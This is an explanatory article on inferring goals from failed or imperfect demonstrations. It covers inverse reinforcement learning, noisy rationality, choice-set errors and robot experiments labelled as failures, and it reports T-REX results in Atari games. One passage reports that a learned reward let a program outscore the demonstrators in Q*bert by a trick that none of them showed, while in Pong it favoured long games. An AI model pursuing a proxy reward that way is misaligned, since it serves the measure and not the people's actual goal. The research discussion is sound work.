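# Learning what people want from failed attempts and imperfect demonstrations

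## How a failed attempt differs from a choice

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone doing it, instead of being programmed by hand. Each record, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations and actions, and the person or program that produced it is the demonstrator. Some methods copy the actions directly. Others try to infer the goal behind them, because a goal often still applies in new circumstances where the same movements would fail. Economists who study purchases also have to infer what people want from what they do, as does a child watching an adult.

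In the textbook setting, the demonstrator is an expert, but ordinary people fumble, plan badly and run into obstacles such as locked doors. A suboptimal demonstration achieves less of the demonstrator's goal than was possible. A failed demonstration does not reach the goal at all, and in robotics someone usually labels it as a failure before the learner gets it.

Suppose a woman falls ill and walks to a clinic for treatment. She finds it shut, so she goes home and uses a home remedy. The next time she is ill, the road to the clinic is flooded, and she uses the remedy again. A learner that looks only at outcomes has two uses of the remedy and no treatment at the clinic to learn from, so it wrongly concludes that she prefers the remedy. She would have gone to the clinic if it had been open and the road dry. The shut door and the flooded road are constraints, which limit what she can do, and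 this is different from what she wants. She wants whatever she would choose if the constraints were removed. Her walk to the shut clinic is a blocked attempt, an action aimed at a goal that an external obstacle keeps her from reaching.

Cases like hers are common. Banerjee et al. report a 2003 survey of public health facilities in Rajasthan, India, based on weekly visits to each facility for over a year. The small local centres, which should open six days a week, were closed 56% of the time on average. The poorest third of the population used public facilities less than the richest third and went to traditional healers instead. *Determinants of Utilization of Health Extension Workers* covers 2,060 caregivers in Ethiopia who had not taken a sick child to the local health post. The most common reason, given by 32.5%, was that the illness was not serious enough. A further reason, given by 20.7%,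 was that they thought the post was not open, while 16.6% said it was too far away and only 11.2% said they preferred informal treatment. Some people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they prefer informal treatment, so the 11.2% could be too low. Even so, a learner that assumed every absent caregiver had rejected the health post would be wrong about many of them.

A learner that took the use of home remedies as a sign of preferring them would be right about some people. In a mountain district of Nepal, *What safety can we talk about when all we see is difficulty* records people who use home remedies because the hospital is not nearby, and others who think that hospital treatment is useless and that prayers work better. Both groups stay away from the hospital, but they want opposite things. A man in Nigeria, quoted in *Health beliefs and (timely) use of facility-based care for under-five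 children*, said of his village's traditional medicine, "It's not that we reject hospitals." A learner that sees only behaviour, without an explanation like his, has more trouble telling what people want.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A reward function is a rule that scores situations or actions by how much someone wants them. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour, which can be useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that people can easily demonstrate tasks such as walking or driving, whereas it is not trivial to write down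 a reward function even for putting a peg in a hole when the only input is camera images.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition of IRL that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in 1998. The learner receives measurements of an agent's behaviour, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. All three inputs matter at the clinic. The learner will misread the trip if its model wrongly shows the door as open, or if the model is right about the door but the learner does not know whether the woman knew about it.

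Most of the classic methods build the reward out of features, which are measurable properties of a situation or action. For the woman these might be the chance of a cure, the hours of walking and the money spent. The reward is then a weighted sum,

$$r(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots$$

where each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ is how much she cares about it, with a negative weight for things she dislikes. The learner guesses the weights, computes a policy that does well under them, compares the features of that policy's behaviour with those of the demonstrations, adjusts the weights and repeats. Many different weightings fit the same behaviour, so every method adds some rule for picking one.

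A learner whose policy has the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator's earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are, because the reward is a weighted sum of those totals. This works well when the demonstrator is an expert, but a learner that matches the totals of a woman who never got treated learns to go untreated.

### Noisy rationality

IRL needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to the reward. The simplest is that people always do what is best for them, so that a choice directly reveals a preference. Nobody behaves like that, and researchers therefore usually assume noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. The standard form, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its value:

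$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,V(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\,V(c'))}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the value of option $c$ to the person, and the denominator sums over all the options the person had. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks well. The choice is random when $\beta$ is zero and becomes perfect as $\beta$ grows without limit (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume that behaviour is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or the product of a closely related rule that adds a bonus for randomness. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses this assumption, as a model of a person's inability to optimise the true reward.

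With any $\beta$ above zero, the formula makes the learner more confident that the woman prefers the remedy each time she uses it. Suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the clinic is worth one unit more to her than the remedy or one unit less. When $\beta$ is 2, the formula gives her a 12% chance of using the remedy by mistake if she prefers the clinic, and an 88% chance of using it if she prefers the remedy. The learner is then 88% sure that she prefers the remedy after one use and 99.8% sure after three. A lower $\beta$ treats her as more erratic, so the learner's confidence grows more slowly, reaching 82% after three uses when $\beta$ is 0.5.

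The learner's mistake is to include the clinic in the denominator as one of her options, when it wasn't an option on those days. Without the clinic, the remedy would have had probability 1 under both hypotheses, and the learner would have learned nothing from her use of it about which she preferred. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn of this risk in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The learner knows the options when someone picks one of two videos, but when someone gives a demonstration, it has to assume what else the person could have done, and it may assume wrongly.

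*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper also reports simulations in small grid worlds with patches of lava, where the robot's list of options differed from the simulated person's real list. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, so the error was often too small to change what the robot did. The average loss varied a lot, and was highest when the best option was missing from the person's list and each list also held options that the other lacked. The clinic is one of the paper's milder types, since the learner's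 list holds everything the woman could do plus the one thing she could not. But a learner that sees the same blocked person every week repeats the error and grows more certain each time.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisily rational model with a fitted $\beta$ can approximate many systematic biases, and that fitting $\beta$ improves the inferred reward. That is plausible for biases that make people erratic, but it does not help when the same obstacle, such as a shut door, stops the person every time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman state the general objection in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). If a person repeatedly misses a preferred option for a systematic reason and the learner treats this as random error, the learner may conclude that the person never preferred it.

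### Four reasons for falling short

People miss their goals through poor execution, limited planning, false belief, or an outside obstacle. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models execution errors and planning errors separately. Its simulated agent sometimes takes an action it did not plan. It also thinks only a limited number of steps ahead before it starts moving, so it can use up a key that it will need later. The agent can also briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" for "pear". Evans and colleagues focus on false belief, and their agents may head for a restaurant without knowing that it has closed.

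Each of these could keep the woman from her treatment. She might take the wrong turning (poor execution), or set out too late to arrive before the clinic closes (limited planning). She might also stay at home because she wrongly thinks it is shut. In these three cases, she could have got treatment if she had been more skilful, far-sighted or better informed. Only the outside obstacle is a constraint in the sense of the clinic example, because the clinic is actually shut or out of reach and nothing she could have done that day would have changed the result.

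The distinction between making a mistake and having limited options is not perfectly clean, since a lack of skill also limits what a person can do, but it matters for the mathematics. A woman who finds the door locked and goes home to the best remedy she has may have made no mistake. Her attempt failed, but her behaviour was optimal given what was possible, so a model that explains shortfalls by adding noise would wrongly treat her failure as an error.

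The reasons can also combine, and an obstacle combined with a false or uncertain belief about it can show an observer what someone wanted. In one situation that Evans and colleagues built, an agent's path leads past a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, and the agent ends up at a vegetarian cafe. If the agent firmly believed that the shop was open, the path makes most sense if it wanted noodles. If it did not believe this, the path is equally likely whether or not it likes noodles. People's actions show the want only if they are wrong, or at least unsure, about the obstacle. A woman who knows that the clinic is shut stays at home, so there is no attempt to observe. It is also unclear from the Ethiopian survey how many of the caregivers who thought the health post was closed were right. For those who were wrong, the reason was a false belief, because the post was open.

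One research field infers the constraints themselves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a grid world. The learner is given the goal, compares the shortest path with the expert's detour, and infers that the avoided squares must be off limits. This works because the method assumes that the reward is known. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same actions, and fixing one makes the other easier to find. Applied to the woman, this method would start from her wanting treatment and conclude, correctly, that something bars the way to the clinic. From the same record of visits, ordinary IRL would assume that the clinic is available and conclude that she does not want it.

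### Three readings of a failure

A learner that knows an attempt failed can treat it as an example of what to avoid. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) summarises such a method by Shiarlis and colleagues, in which someone labels each demonstration a success or a failure, and the learner looks for a policy that matches the features of the successes and departs from those of the failures. Many methods don't use failures, which *TW-CRL* (2025) criticises. Avoidance makes sense when the failure lay in how the person acted, such as gripping a cup too loosely, but it could harm the woman. If her record holds several blocked trips and no successful one, the feature that most clearly marks the failures is walking towards the clinic, and a learner that avoids it infers the opposite of what she wants.

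A failure can also be treated as a low-quality attempt. Lifting a cup and then dropping it is better than never touching it, and a learner that knows which attempts were better can try to work out what made them better and do more of it, going beyond the best attempt it has seen. Researchers call this extrapolation, and it usually starts from a ranking of the demonstrations. But the demonstrations have to show the direction of improvement. If the woman's record contains days with no treatment, days with a weak remedy and days with a stronger one, the learner can infer from their ranking that stronger remedies are better. It can't infer that the clinic is better unless the features include a quantity that is higher at the clinic, such as the chance of a cure.

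The learner can also treat the failure as a sign of an unreached goal, and ask which goal would have led a planner to act this way. This is inverse planning, and it is close to what people do without thinking. Alanqary and colleagues showed volunteers an agent in a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. The agent used a key on the first door towards the red gem, then got stuck at a second door. The volunteers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. At the same moment, a Boltzmann model that assumed near-optimal planning lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

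That model made the same mistake as the learner that infers the woman wanted her remedy. The volunteers did not make it, which is encouraging, but they were given a short list of possible goals, and the agent had locked itself out by planning badly. The woman did nothing wrong, and her observer may never have thought of the clinic. Can any of the three readings be used to work out what people like her wanted when a constraint kept them from getting it?

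## Robot experiments with demonstrations labelled as failures

Researchers can test these readings directly with robots by recording a person's failed attempt, labelling it as a failure and seeing whether the robot manages the task. *Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) looks at the extreme case, in which every demonstration is a failure. Most methods assume that at least one demonstration succeeded, so someone who wants a robot to do a task they can't do themselves must first master it or pay an expert to demonstrate it.

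In one of their tasks, a square foam block sticks out over the edge of a table, and the robot has to push it up from below so that it stands on end. The arm can't stay in contact with the block the whole way, so the block has to fly the last part. It falls back if it is moving too slowly and topples over the other side if it is moving too fast. In the other task, the robot uses a catapult to launch a small ball into a basket on the opposite wall. For each task, a person guided the robot's arm through the movement by hand twice and failed both times. The robot had only these two failures to learn from.

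### Searching around two failures

The method in Grollman and Billard's *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011) assumes that the person is trying to do the task and tries to correct earlier errors. If two attempts agree on some part of the movement, that part is probably right. If they differ, both are probably wrong there, and the difference between them suggests how widely to search. For example, if one attempt hits the block too gently and the other too hard, a good speed is probably somewhere between the two. Grollman and Billard were inspired by a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, in which toddlers completed acts that they had only seen adults fail at.

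The robot first fits a statistical model to the two attempts. For each position of the arm, the model gives a bell curve over the speeds that the person used there. A robot that learns from successes would move at the average speed, which makes sense if the demonstrations are scattered around a good movement. But the average of two failures may well be another failure. Grollman and Billard therefore replace the bell curve with a shape they call a donut, which is twice a wide bell curve minus a narrow one with the same centre:

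$$D(x) = 2\,N(x;\,\mu,\,\Sigma_{\text{wide}}) - N(x;\,\mu,\,\Sigma_{\text{narrow}})$$

Here $x$ is a speed, $\mu$ is the average speed, and $N$ is a bell curve with the given centre and spread. Subtracting the narrow curve makes a hole at the average, so that the likeliest speeds lie on either side of it. The depth and width of the hole depend on an exploration setting

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{1+V}$$

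where $V$ measures how much the speeds vary at that point. If the attempts agree exactly, $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are both zero, the hole disappears and the robot copies the person. If $V$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and if $V$ is 9, it is 0.9. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the average speed becomes almost impossible.

At each moment the robot moves at a speed where the donut curve peaks. If the trial fails, the robot adds it to the data, refits the model and tries again. It gets no score for how close it came. Even so, Grollman and Billard (2012) report in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* that it flipped the block after an average of 4.2 trials across 10 different pairs of failed demonstrations, and got the ball into the basket after an average of 6.7 trials across three pairs.

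They also ran a version in which cameras scored each trial, for example by how far from the basket's rim the ball hit the wall. This let them compare the donut method with PoWER, an established method that takes an average of earlier trials, weighted towards those with higher scores, and adds random variation.

| Average number of attempts needed | Block | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Donut method, no score | 4.2 | 6.7 |
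| Donut method, with score | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 7.67 ± 0.58 |
| PoWER, with score | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 11.00 ± 5.29 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.11 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

Grollman and Billard acknowledge that the averages for the two methods may not differ reliably, but the donut method was much more consistent. They attribute this to the method searching mainly where the person's attempts differed, whereas PoWER varies every part of the movement equally. The score made no visible difference to the donut method, which suggests that most of the useful information was already in the two failures. However, both tasks were simple and involved moving a single joint.

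The method did worse when there was more to get right. Grollman and Billard asked six people to choose settings, such as the ball's position and the shot's speed and angle, for a simulated robot playing minigolf, and to do a similar abstract task with only one correct setting. The robot then searched for a success using only the people's failures. With one person's 33 failures on a hard task, it needed 446 trials when it searched around all of them, 135 when it also avoided the exact settings that had failed, and 51 when it centred the search on the person's last attempt. With another person's eight failures, the same searches took about 13,000, 274,000 and 65,000 trials. Searching near the last attempt did best overall, and Grollman and Billard infer that people improve as they go, so late failures are a better guide than early ones.

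They blame the poor results on a lack of feedback. A cluster of failed attempts could mean that the person thought success was near, or that the person had tried everything there and the robot should look elsewhere. They suggest that a human observer could grade each trial as better or worse, which would give the robot information similar to the ranked demonstrations used by T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*.

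This method would handle the woman who found the clinic shut better than one that avoids whatever failures have in common. If she walked to the clinic the same way each time, it would count the walk as correct and copy it. But no variation in how she walks will open the door, so the search would never end. Its assumption that people correct their errors would also fail here, because the sensible correction after several wasted trips is to stop going. Her last attempt to get well would then be the home remedy, and a search centred on it would look in the wrong place.

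### Matching successes and moving away from failures

The donut method produces movements but does not represent the goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) learn a reward function from successful and failed demonstrations, using the failures to help choose among the many reward functions that fit the same successes.

They build on a method called maximum causal entropy IRL. Like the classic methods, it looks for a policy that matches the demonstrations' average feature totals, or counts. Among all the policies that do, it picks the most random one, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. Shiarlis and colleagues still match the counts of the successes, but they add a term that favours policies whose counts differ from those of the failures. The resulting reward adds two weights for each feature $\phi_k$:

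$$R(s,a) = \sum_k \left(w^D_k + w^F_k\right)\phi_k(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is a situation and $a$ an action, $w^D_k$ is the weight learned from the successes and $w^F_k$ the weight learned from the failures. The learner adjusts $w^D_k$ in small steps, raising it if the policy's count for the feature is lower than in the successes and lowering it if the count is higher. It calculates the failure weight directly:

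$$w^F_k = \frac{\mu^\pi_k - \tilde\mu^F_k}{\lambda}$$

where $\mu^\pi_k$ is the policy's count, starting from the situations in which the failures started, $\tilde\mu^F_k$ is the count in the failures, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the failure weights small.

Suppose a robot is learning to lift a cup, $\lambda$ is 10, and one feature counts the moments when its grip is firm. If the policy's count is 3 and the failures' count is 1, the weight is $(3-1)/10 = +0.2$, so the reward encourages a firm grip. A second feature counts the moments when the cup is tilted. If the policy's count is 3 and the failures' count is 4, the weight is $(3-4)/10 = -0.1$, so the reward discourages tilting. The rule pushes the policy further in whichever direction it already differs from the failures, whether or not that direction is good. The policy still has to match the successes' counts, which limits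 this effect.

The success weights change a little in each round, while the failure weights jump straight to their new values. A small change in the policy can therefore cause a large change in the failure weights, which changes the policy again, and the learning may oscillate. To avoid this, Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$, so that the failures hardly count, and lower it by a fixed factor in each round until it reaches a minimum. The successes then shape the policy before the failures have much effect. In the example of the firm grip, a $\lambda$ of 1,000 would give a weight of 0.002, and a $\lambda$ of 1 would give 2.

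### What the failed demonstrators were doing

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated grid, where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. They wrote one reward function for the successful demonstrator and another for the failing one, and generated demonstrations from the best policy for each. Each set covered five starting situations. Over 20 runs, they compared their method with ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, which used only the successes.

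In the "contrasting" version, the successful demonstrator earned reward for reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle, and the failed one for being in the same square as the obstacle. In the "overlapping" version, the failed demonstrator earned reward for reaching the target and for colliding. In the "complementary" version, the successful demonstrator earned reward only for reaching the target and the failed one only for hitting the obstacle, so the successes alone did not show that collisions were bad. Measured by the successful demonstrator's reward, the new method beat ordinary IRL in all three. In the contrasting version, it kept its advantage even when the number of starting situations for the successes rose from 5 to 2,000 while the number for the failures stayed at 5. The reward maps help to explain this advantage. Ordinary IRL learned a flat reward around the obstacle, whereas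 the new method learned a low reward for the obstacle and its surroundings, which a robot could use from a new starting point.

The second simulation was the Factory problem, a standard planning benchmark in which a program shapes, paints, cleans and joins parts. It has 512 states and 10 actions. Over 15 runs, the new method again earned more than ordinary IRL under the successful demonstrator's reward, and came very close to the original policy. It earned less than ordinary IRL under the failed demonstrator's reward.

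The third test used a remotely steered telepresence robot. An expert drove it towards the person it was meant to interact with, avoiding other people in a socially appropriate way, and the researchers recorded 47 of these drives with motion capture in an area five metres square. For safety, they collected the 59 failures in a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knows the true reward for polite driving, so they ran ordinary IRL on each set, treated the two resulting rewards as the true ones and generated new demonstrations from them. Over six runs, the new method substantially outperformed ordinary IRL on the polite reward and did about as well at avoiding the rude one. This is weaker evidence than the use of a real robot suggests, because the demonstrations were generated from rewards that IRL had already found. Shiarlis and colleagues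 left driving the robot with a learned policy to future work.

These results show that the mathematics works, but nearly all of the demonstrators labelled as failures did what they were trying to do. A driver who deliberately runs a robot into people is one example. In the Factory problem, the finished joint had a weight of +0.4 in the successful demonstrator's reward and −2 in the failed demonstrator's, so the program that produced the failures was good at keeping the parts apart. Learning to behave differently from the failures is clearly right when they come from someone with the opposite goal, but people who fail by accident usually have the same goal as people who succeed.

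### Near misses

An accidental failure can share most of its features with what the person wanted. Suppose one feature counts the moments when the robot's hand is close to the cup. The count is 4 when people lift the cup, and also when they reach for it in the same way but drop it at the end. The policy starts with a count of 1. With $\lambda$ at 10, the failure weight is $(1-4)/10 = -0.3$, so the reward penalises being close to the cup, even though the robot has to be close to lift it.

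Shiarlis and colleagues anticipate this objection and call such cases partial failures. They reply that the successes pull the policy towards a count of 4, and once it gets there, the failure weight is $(4-4)/10 = 0$ and the penalty disappears. If the two sets instead differ on a feature, such as a firm grip with a count of 3 in the successes and 1 in the failures, the policy moves towards 3 and the failure weight settles at +0.2, which pushes the policy in the same direction as the successes do. The overlapping version of the grid experiment supports this reply, because the failed demonstrator there also headed for the target and the method still did better than ordinary IRL.

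The reply is sound, but it needs successful demonstrations. Without them, only the failure weight is learned from data, and nothing draws the policy towards the cup. The policy starts with a count of 1 and a weight of −0.3, learns to keep away from the cup, and ends with a count of 0 and a weight of −0.4. As with the woman's blocked trips, the learner ends up avoiding what the person wanted. The reply also needs a feature that separates success from failure. If the robot measured closeness to the cup but nothing about the grip, the successes and failures would have the same counts, and the robot would learn nothing from the failures.

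A better test uses unintended failures. Three years after Shiarlis and colleagues, Xie, Li and Zhang collected such failures for *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from people trying to grasp a block or a mug with a simulated robot in virtual reality. A physics engine determined whether each grasp held. There were 87 successes and 33 failures with the block, and 76 successes and 44 failures with the mug. The failures looked much like the successes until the last few steps, when the fingers touched the object slightly away from the right place.

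Xie and colleagues assign probabilities to reward functions. A reward becomes more probable if the successful demonstrations score well under it, and if the policy it produces resembles the successes more than the failures. They measure resemblance by comparing which weightings of the features each set of choices allows, since a choice that was the best one rules out some weightings. They compare the limits from the policy's choices with those from each set of demonstrations. In one variant, if the policy starts to resemble the failures more than the successes, the method drops this comparison and uses ordinary Bayesian IRL, which learns only from successes.

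With two successes for every failure, this variant's error on the mug was 2.44%, against 5.19% for the best of the four older methods, which also used failures. On the block, it was 0.72% against 1.15%. The error compares the rewards for the robot's grasps with those for the successful human grasps, using a reward function that Xie and colleagues built from the successful grasps. So the failures helped the robot grasp as the successful people did, and the many successes had already made its goal clear.

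### Failed robot data in 2026

Work on failed demonstrations has since moved from small sets of hand-chosen features to large neural networks that turn camera images into movements. These networks copy demonstrations without inferring a reward, but training them on failures raises the same problem of how to use a failure without rejecting its good parts.

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, use the robot's own failures. They start with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. They let it attempt tasks, keep the failed attempts, and train two movement generators, one on successes and one on failures. When the robot acts, the method steers the success generator's movement away from the failure generator's, and it steers more strongly the more the two movements differ. At the start of a task, both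 generators produce much the same reach toward the object, so the method steers only weakly, because strong steering would suppress valid movements. The steering becomes stronger once the failure generator's movement leads toward a bad grip or drifts away from the object.

In a simulated task of putting a can and then a banana on a plate, the network succeeded in 39.3% of attempts when trained only on successes. Training on corrected versions of its failures as well raised this to 56.0%. A push of constant strength gave 59.3%, and the adaptive push gave 71.3%. Making the adaptive push five times as strong lowered the success rate to 66.0%, which fits the worry about near misses. On a real robot arm that had to pick up a yellow cube, the success rate over 50 trials rose from 50% to 92% when Zheng and colleagues switched the push on in the same trained network. This gain is large but comes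 from a single simple task.

In *CARF*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026) learn from attempts that went wrong while people were controlling a real robot remotely. The operators stopped as soon as they saw that they could not recover. For simulated tasks, Zhao and colleagues made failures by disturbing successful demonstrations. They train a scorer on successes and artificially spoiled copies of them to estimate how far each movement advances the task. The scorer then divides each real failure into parts, and the network imitates the parts that made progress and moves away from those that caused the failure. The method discards anything in between.

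Zhao and colleagues trained a network to hang a mug on a stand. With 100 successful demonstrations, it managed the task in 50% of 20 trials. Adding 26 failures as if they were ordinary demonstrations lowered the rate to 35%. Imitating only the useful parts of the failures gave 70%, moving away from the bad parts without imitating the useful ones gave 60%, and doing both gave 85%. Twenty trials is a small number, but simply adding the failures made the results worse in all five of their tasks, including the three simulated ones with 100 trials each. Zhao and colleagues also warn that choosing data by its similarity to successes is risky, because a movement can look almost right and still contain the mistake that ruined the attempt.

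*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata, 2026) reports an experiment in which near misses were the most useful failures. A person controlled a simulated arm that had to lift a cube, succeeding 50 times and failing 50 times. A standard network trained on the successes lifted the cube in 71.0% of attempts, and adding all the failures barely changed this (71.6%). The researchers then gave the network a small set of extra values for each demonstration and trained it to attend to different information in successes and failures, which raised the rate to 77.8%. They also used these learned differences to sort the failures by how close they were to the successes. Training on the successes plus the 10 closest failures gave 79.4%, while adding the 10 most distant instead gave 71.8%. The results varied by several points between training runs, and the middle 10 did almost as well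 as the closest (78.6%), so the safest conclusion is that failures unlike any success add little.

Their explanation is that a close failure isolates the detail that made the difference. This doesn't contradict the objection to moving away from near misses, because the 50 successes show which parts to keep. A near miss differs from what the person wanted in only a few places, and without the successes the learner couldn't tell those places from the rest of the attempt.

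### Who decides that an attempt failed

In all these experiments, an attempt counts as a failure because it missed a goal that somebody had already set. A human observer stopped Grollman and Billard's robot when it succeeded, a physics engine tested the grasps that Xie and colleagues recorded, and Zhao and colleagues' operators could see when they had ruined an attempt. In *Learning from Failures*, a study of language models, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) instead use "failure" to mean a pair of answers that a learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

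An engineer can label a dropped mug as a failure without asking anyone, because the engineer chose the task. Labelling the woman's trip to the clinic as a failure requires knowing that she went there for treatment. If she had been visiting a friend next door to the clinic, the same walk would have been a success. The label would therefore tell the learner much of what it was supposed to learn from her behaviour, but not that she failed because the clinic was shut. The robots in these experiments improved because a better movement was available. None of the experiments included a task that an outside obstacle had made impossible.

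## Simulations with ranked demonstrations

Labelling an attempt as a failure does not show how close it came to succeeding. People can often judge which of two poor attempts was better, even at tasks they can't do themselves. T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, learns from such judgements. Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, aiming for a learner that could do better than its demonstrator.

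Ordinary IRL rarely manages this, because it looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look close to optimal, however poor they are. T-REX instead looks for a reward function that explains their ranking. Ordinary IRL also has to guard against a useless answer, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. A single ranked pair rules this answer out, because a zero reward can't explain why one demonstration is better than another.

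### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX starts with recordings that someone has ranked from worst to best. The recordings need to show only the situations, so the method also works on videos that don't reveal which buttons the demonstrator pressed. A neural network gives each situation a reward, and a recording's total is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the network until better-ranked recordings have higher totals.

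To do this, T-REX uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing comparisons between pairs. It turns the totals of two recordings, $A$ and $B$, into the probability that a judge ranks $B$ higher:

$$P(A \prec B) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_{s \in A} \hat r(s)$$

Here $\hat r(s)$ is the network's reward for situation $s$. This is the Boltzmann formula for noisy rationality with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and if $B$'s total is higher by 1, it is 73%. Training then minimises a loss, which adds up a penalty for every ranked pair:

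$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{A \prec B} \log P(A \prec B)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the network gives the judge's ranking a probability of 50%, 0.31 at 73% and 2.3 at 10%. Correcting the pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order therefore reduces the loss most.

Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore trained on thousands of pairs of short clips, ranking each clip by the recording it came from. For the Atari video games they used 6,000 pairs of clips, each clip between 50 and 100 observations long. Some of these comparisons are wrong, because a clip may show a mistake in a good game or a lucky moment in a bad one. The network has to learn a reward that fits most of the comparisons.

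In the Atari experiments, the clip from the better game had to start no earlier in its game than the other clip did. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing both clips at random. They suggest that it avoids comparing the opening of a good game with a late stage of a bad one, and that it favours rewards that rise as the game goes on. The second effect builds in an assumption that being further along is better. In the racing game Enduro, short clips did not produce a program that could score at all, so the researchers used whole games with most of the frames removed.

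In the last step, a reinforcement learning program practises the task to maximize the learned reward, without access to the real score. Brown and colleagues also covered the score and the number of lives on the screen while training the reward network, because it might otherwise have learned to read them.

### What the programs scored

Most of the demonstrators in these experiments were partly trained programs. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained a program on the real score, saved copies of it at intervals and recorded 12 complete games played by those copies. They ranked the recordings by the real score and gave T-REX the recordings and the ranking, but not the scores. In a second experiment, paid workers ranked the same recordings instead.

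| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by real score | T-REX, ranked by workers | Pairs that workers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
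| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. A method that copied behaviour from the same recordings did worse than the average demonstration in every game. T-REX's scores were modest even for 2019. The best Beam Rider demonstration in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues scored 19,844. That study combined demonstrations with about 3,400 comparisons, and its program beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. T-REX used at most 66 comparisons, but its demonstrators were much weaker. The figures in the table are the best of three training runs, which makes T-REX look more reliable than it was.

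A learner can outscore the demonstrator without having learned the demonstrator's goal. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while being chased by enemies. T-REX scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, but its learned reward tracked the real score poorly when Brown and colleagues tested it on other recorded games. The program had found a repeatable trick that none of the demonstrations showed, which was to lure an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward was highest for long games without a clear winner. The program still lost by an average of two points, compared with six in the best demonstration.

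T-REX scored zero in Hero, where the player must get through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people. Brown and colleagues blame the game's complexity and a reward that extrapolated badly. Copying the demonstrations scored 2,167, so the learner would have done better here without trying to infer a goal.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three simulated robots, each of which had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. It worked well on two of them. When T-REX learned from only the worst recordings of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the robot travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration. The robot was still crawling in those demonstrations, and T-REX learned to crawl faster. Hopper, a one-legged robot, travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 in the best demonstration and 15.9 for a program trained on the real reward. Brown and colleagues also added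 a small penalty for effort by hand, but the penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

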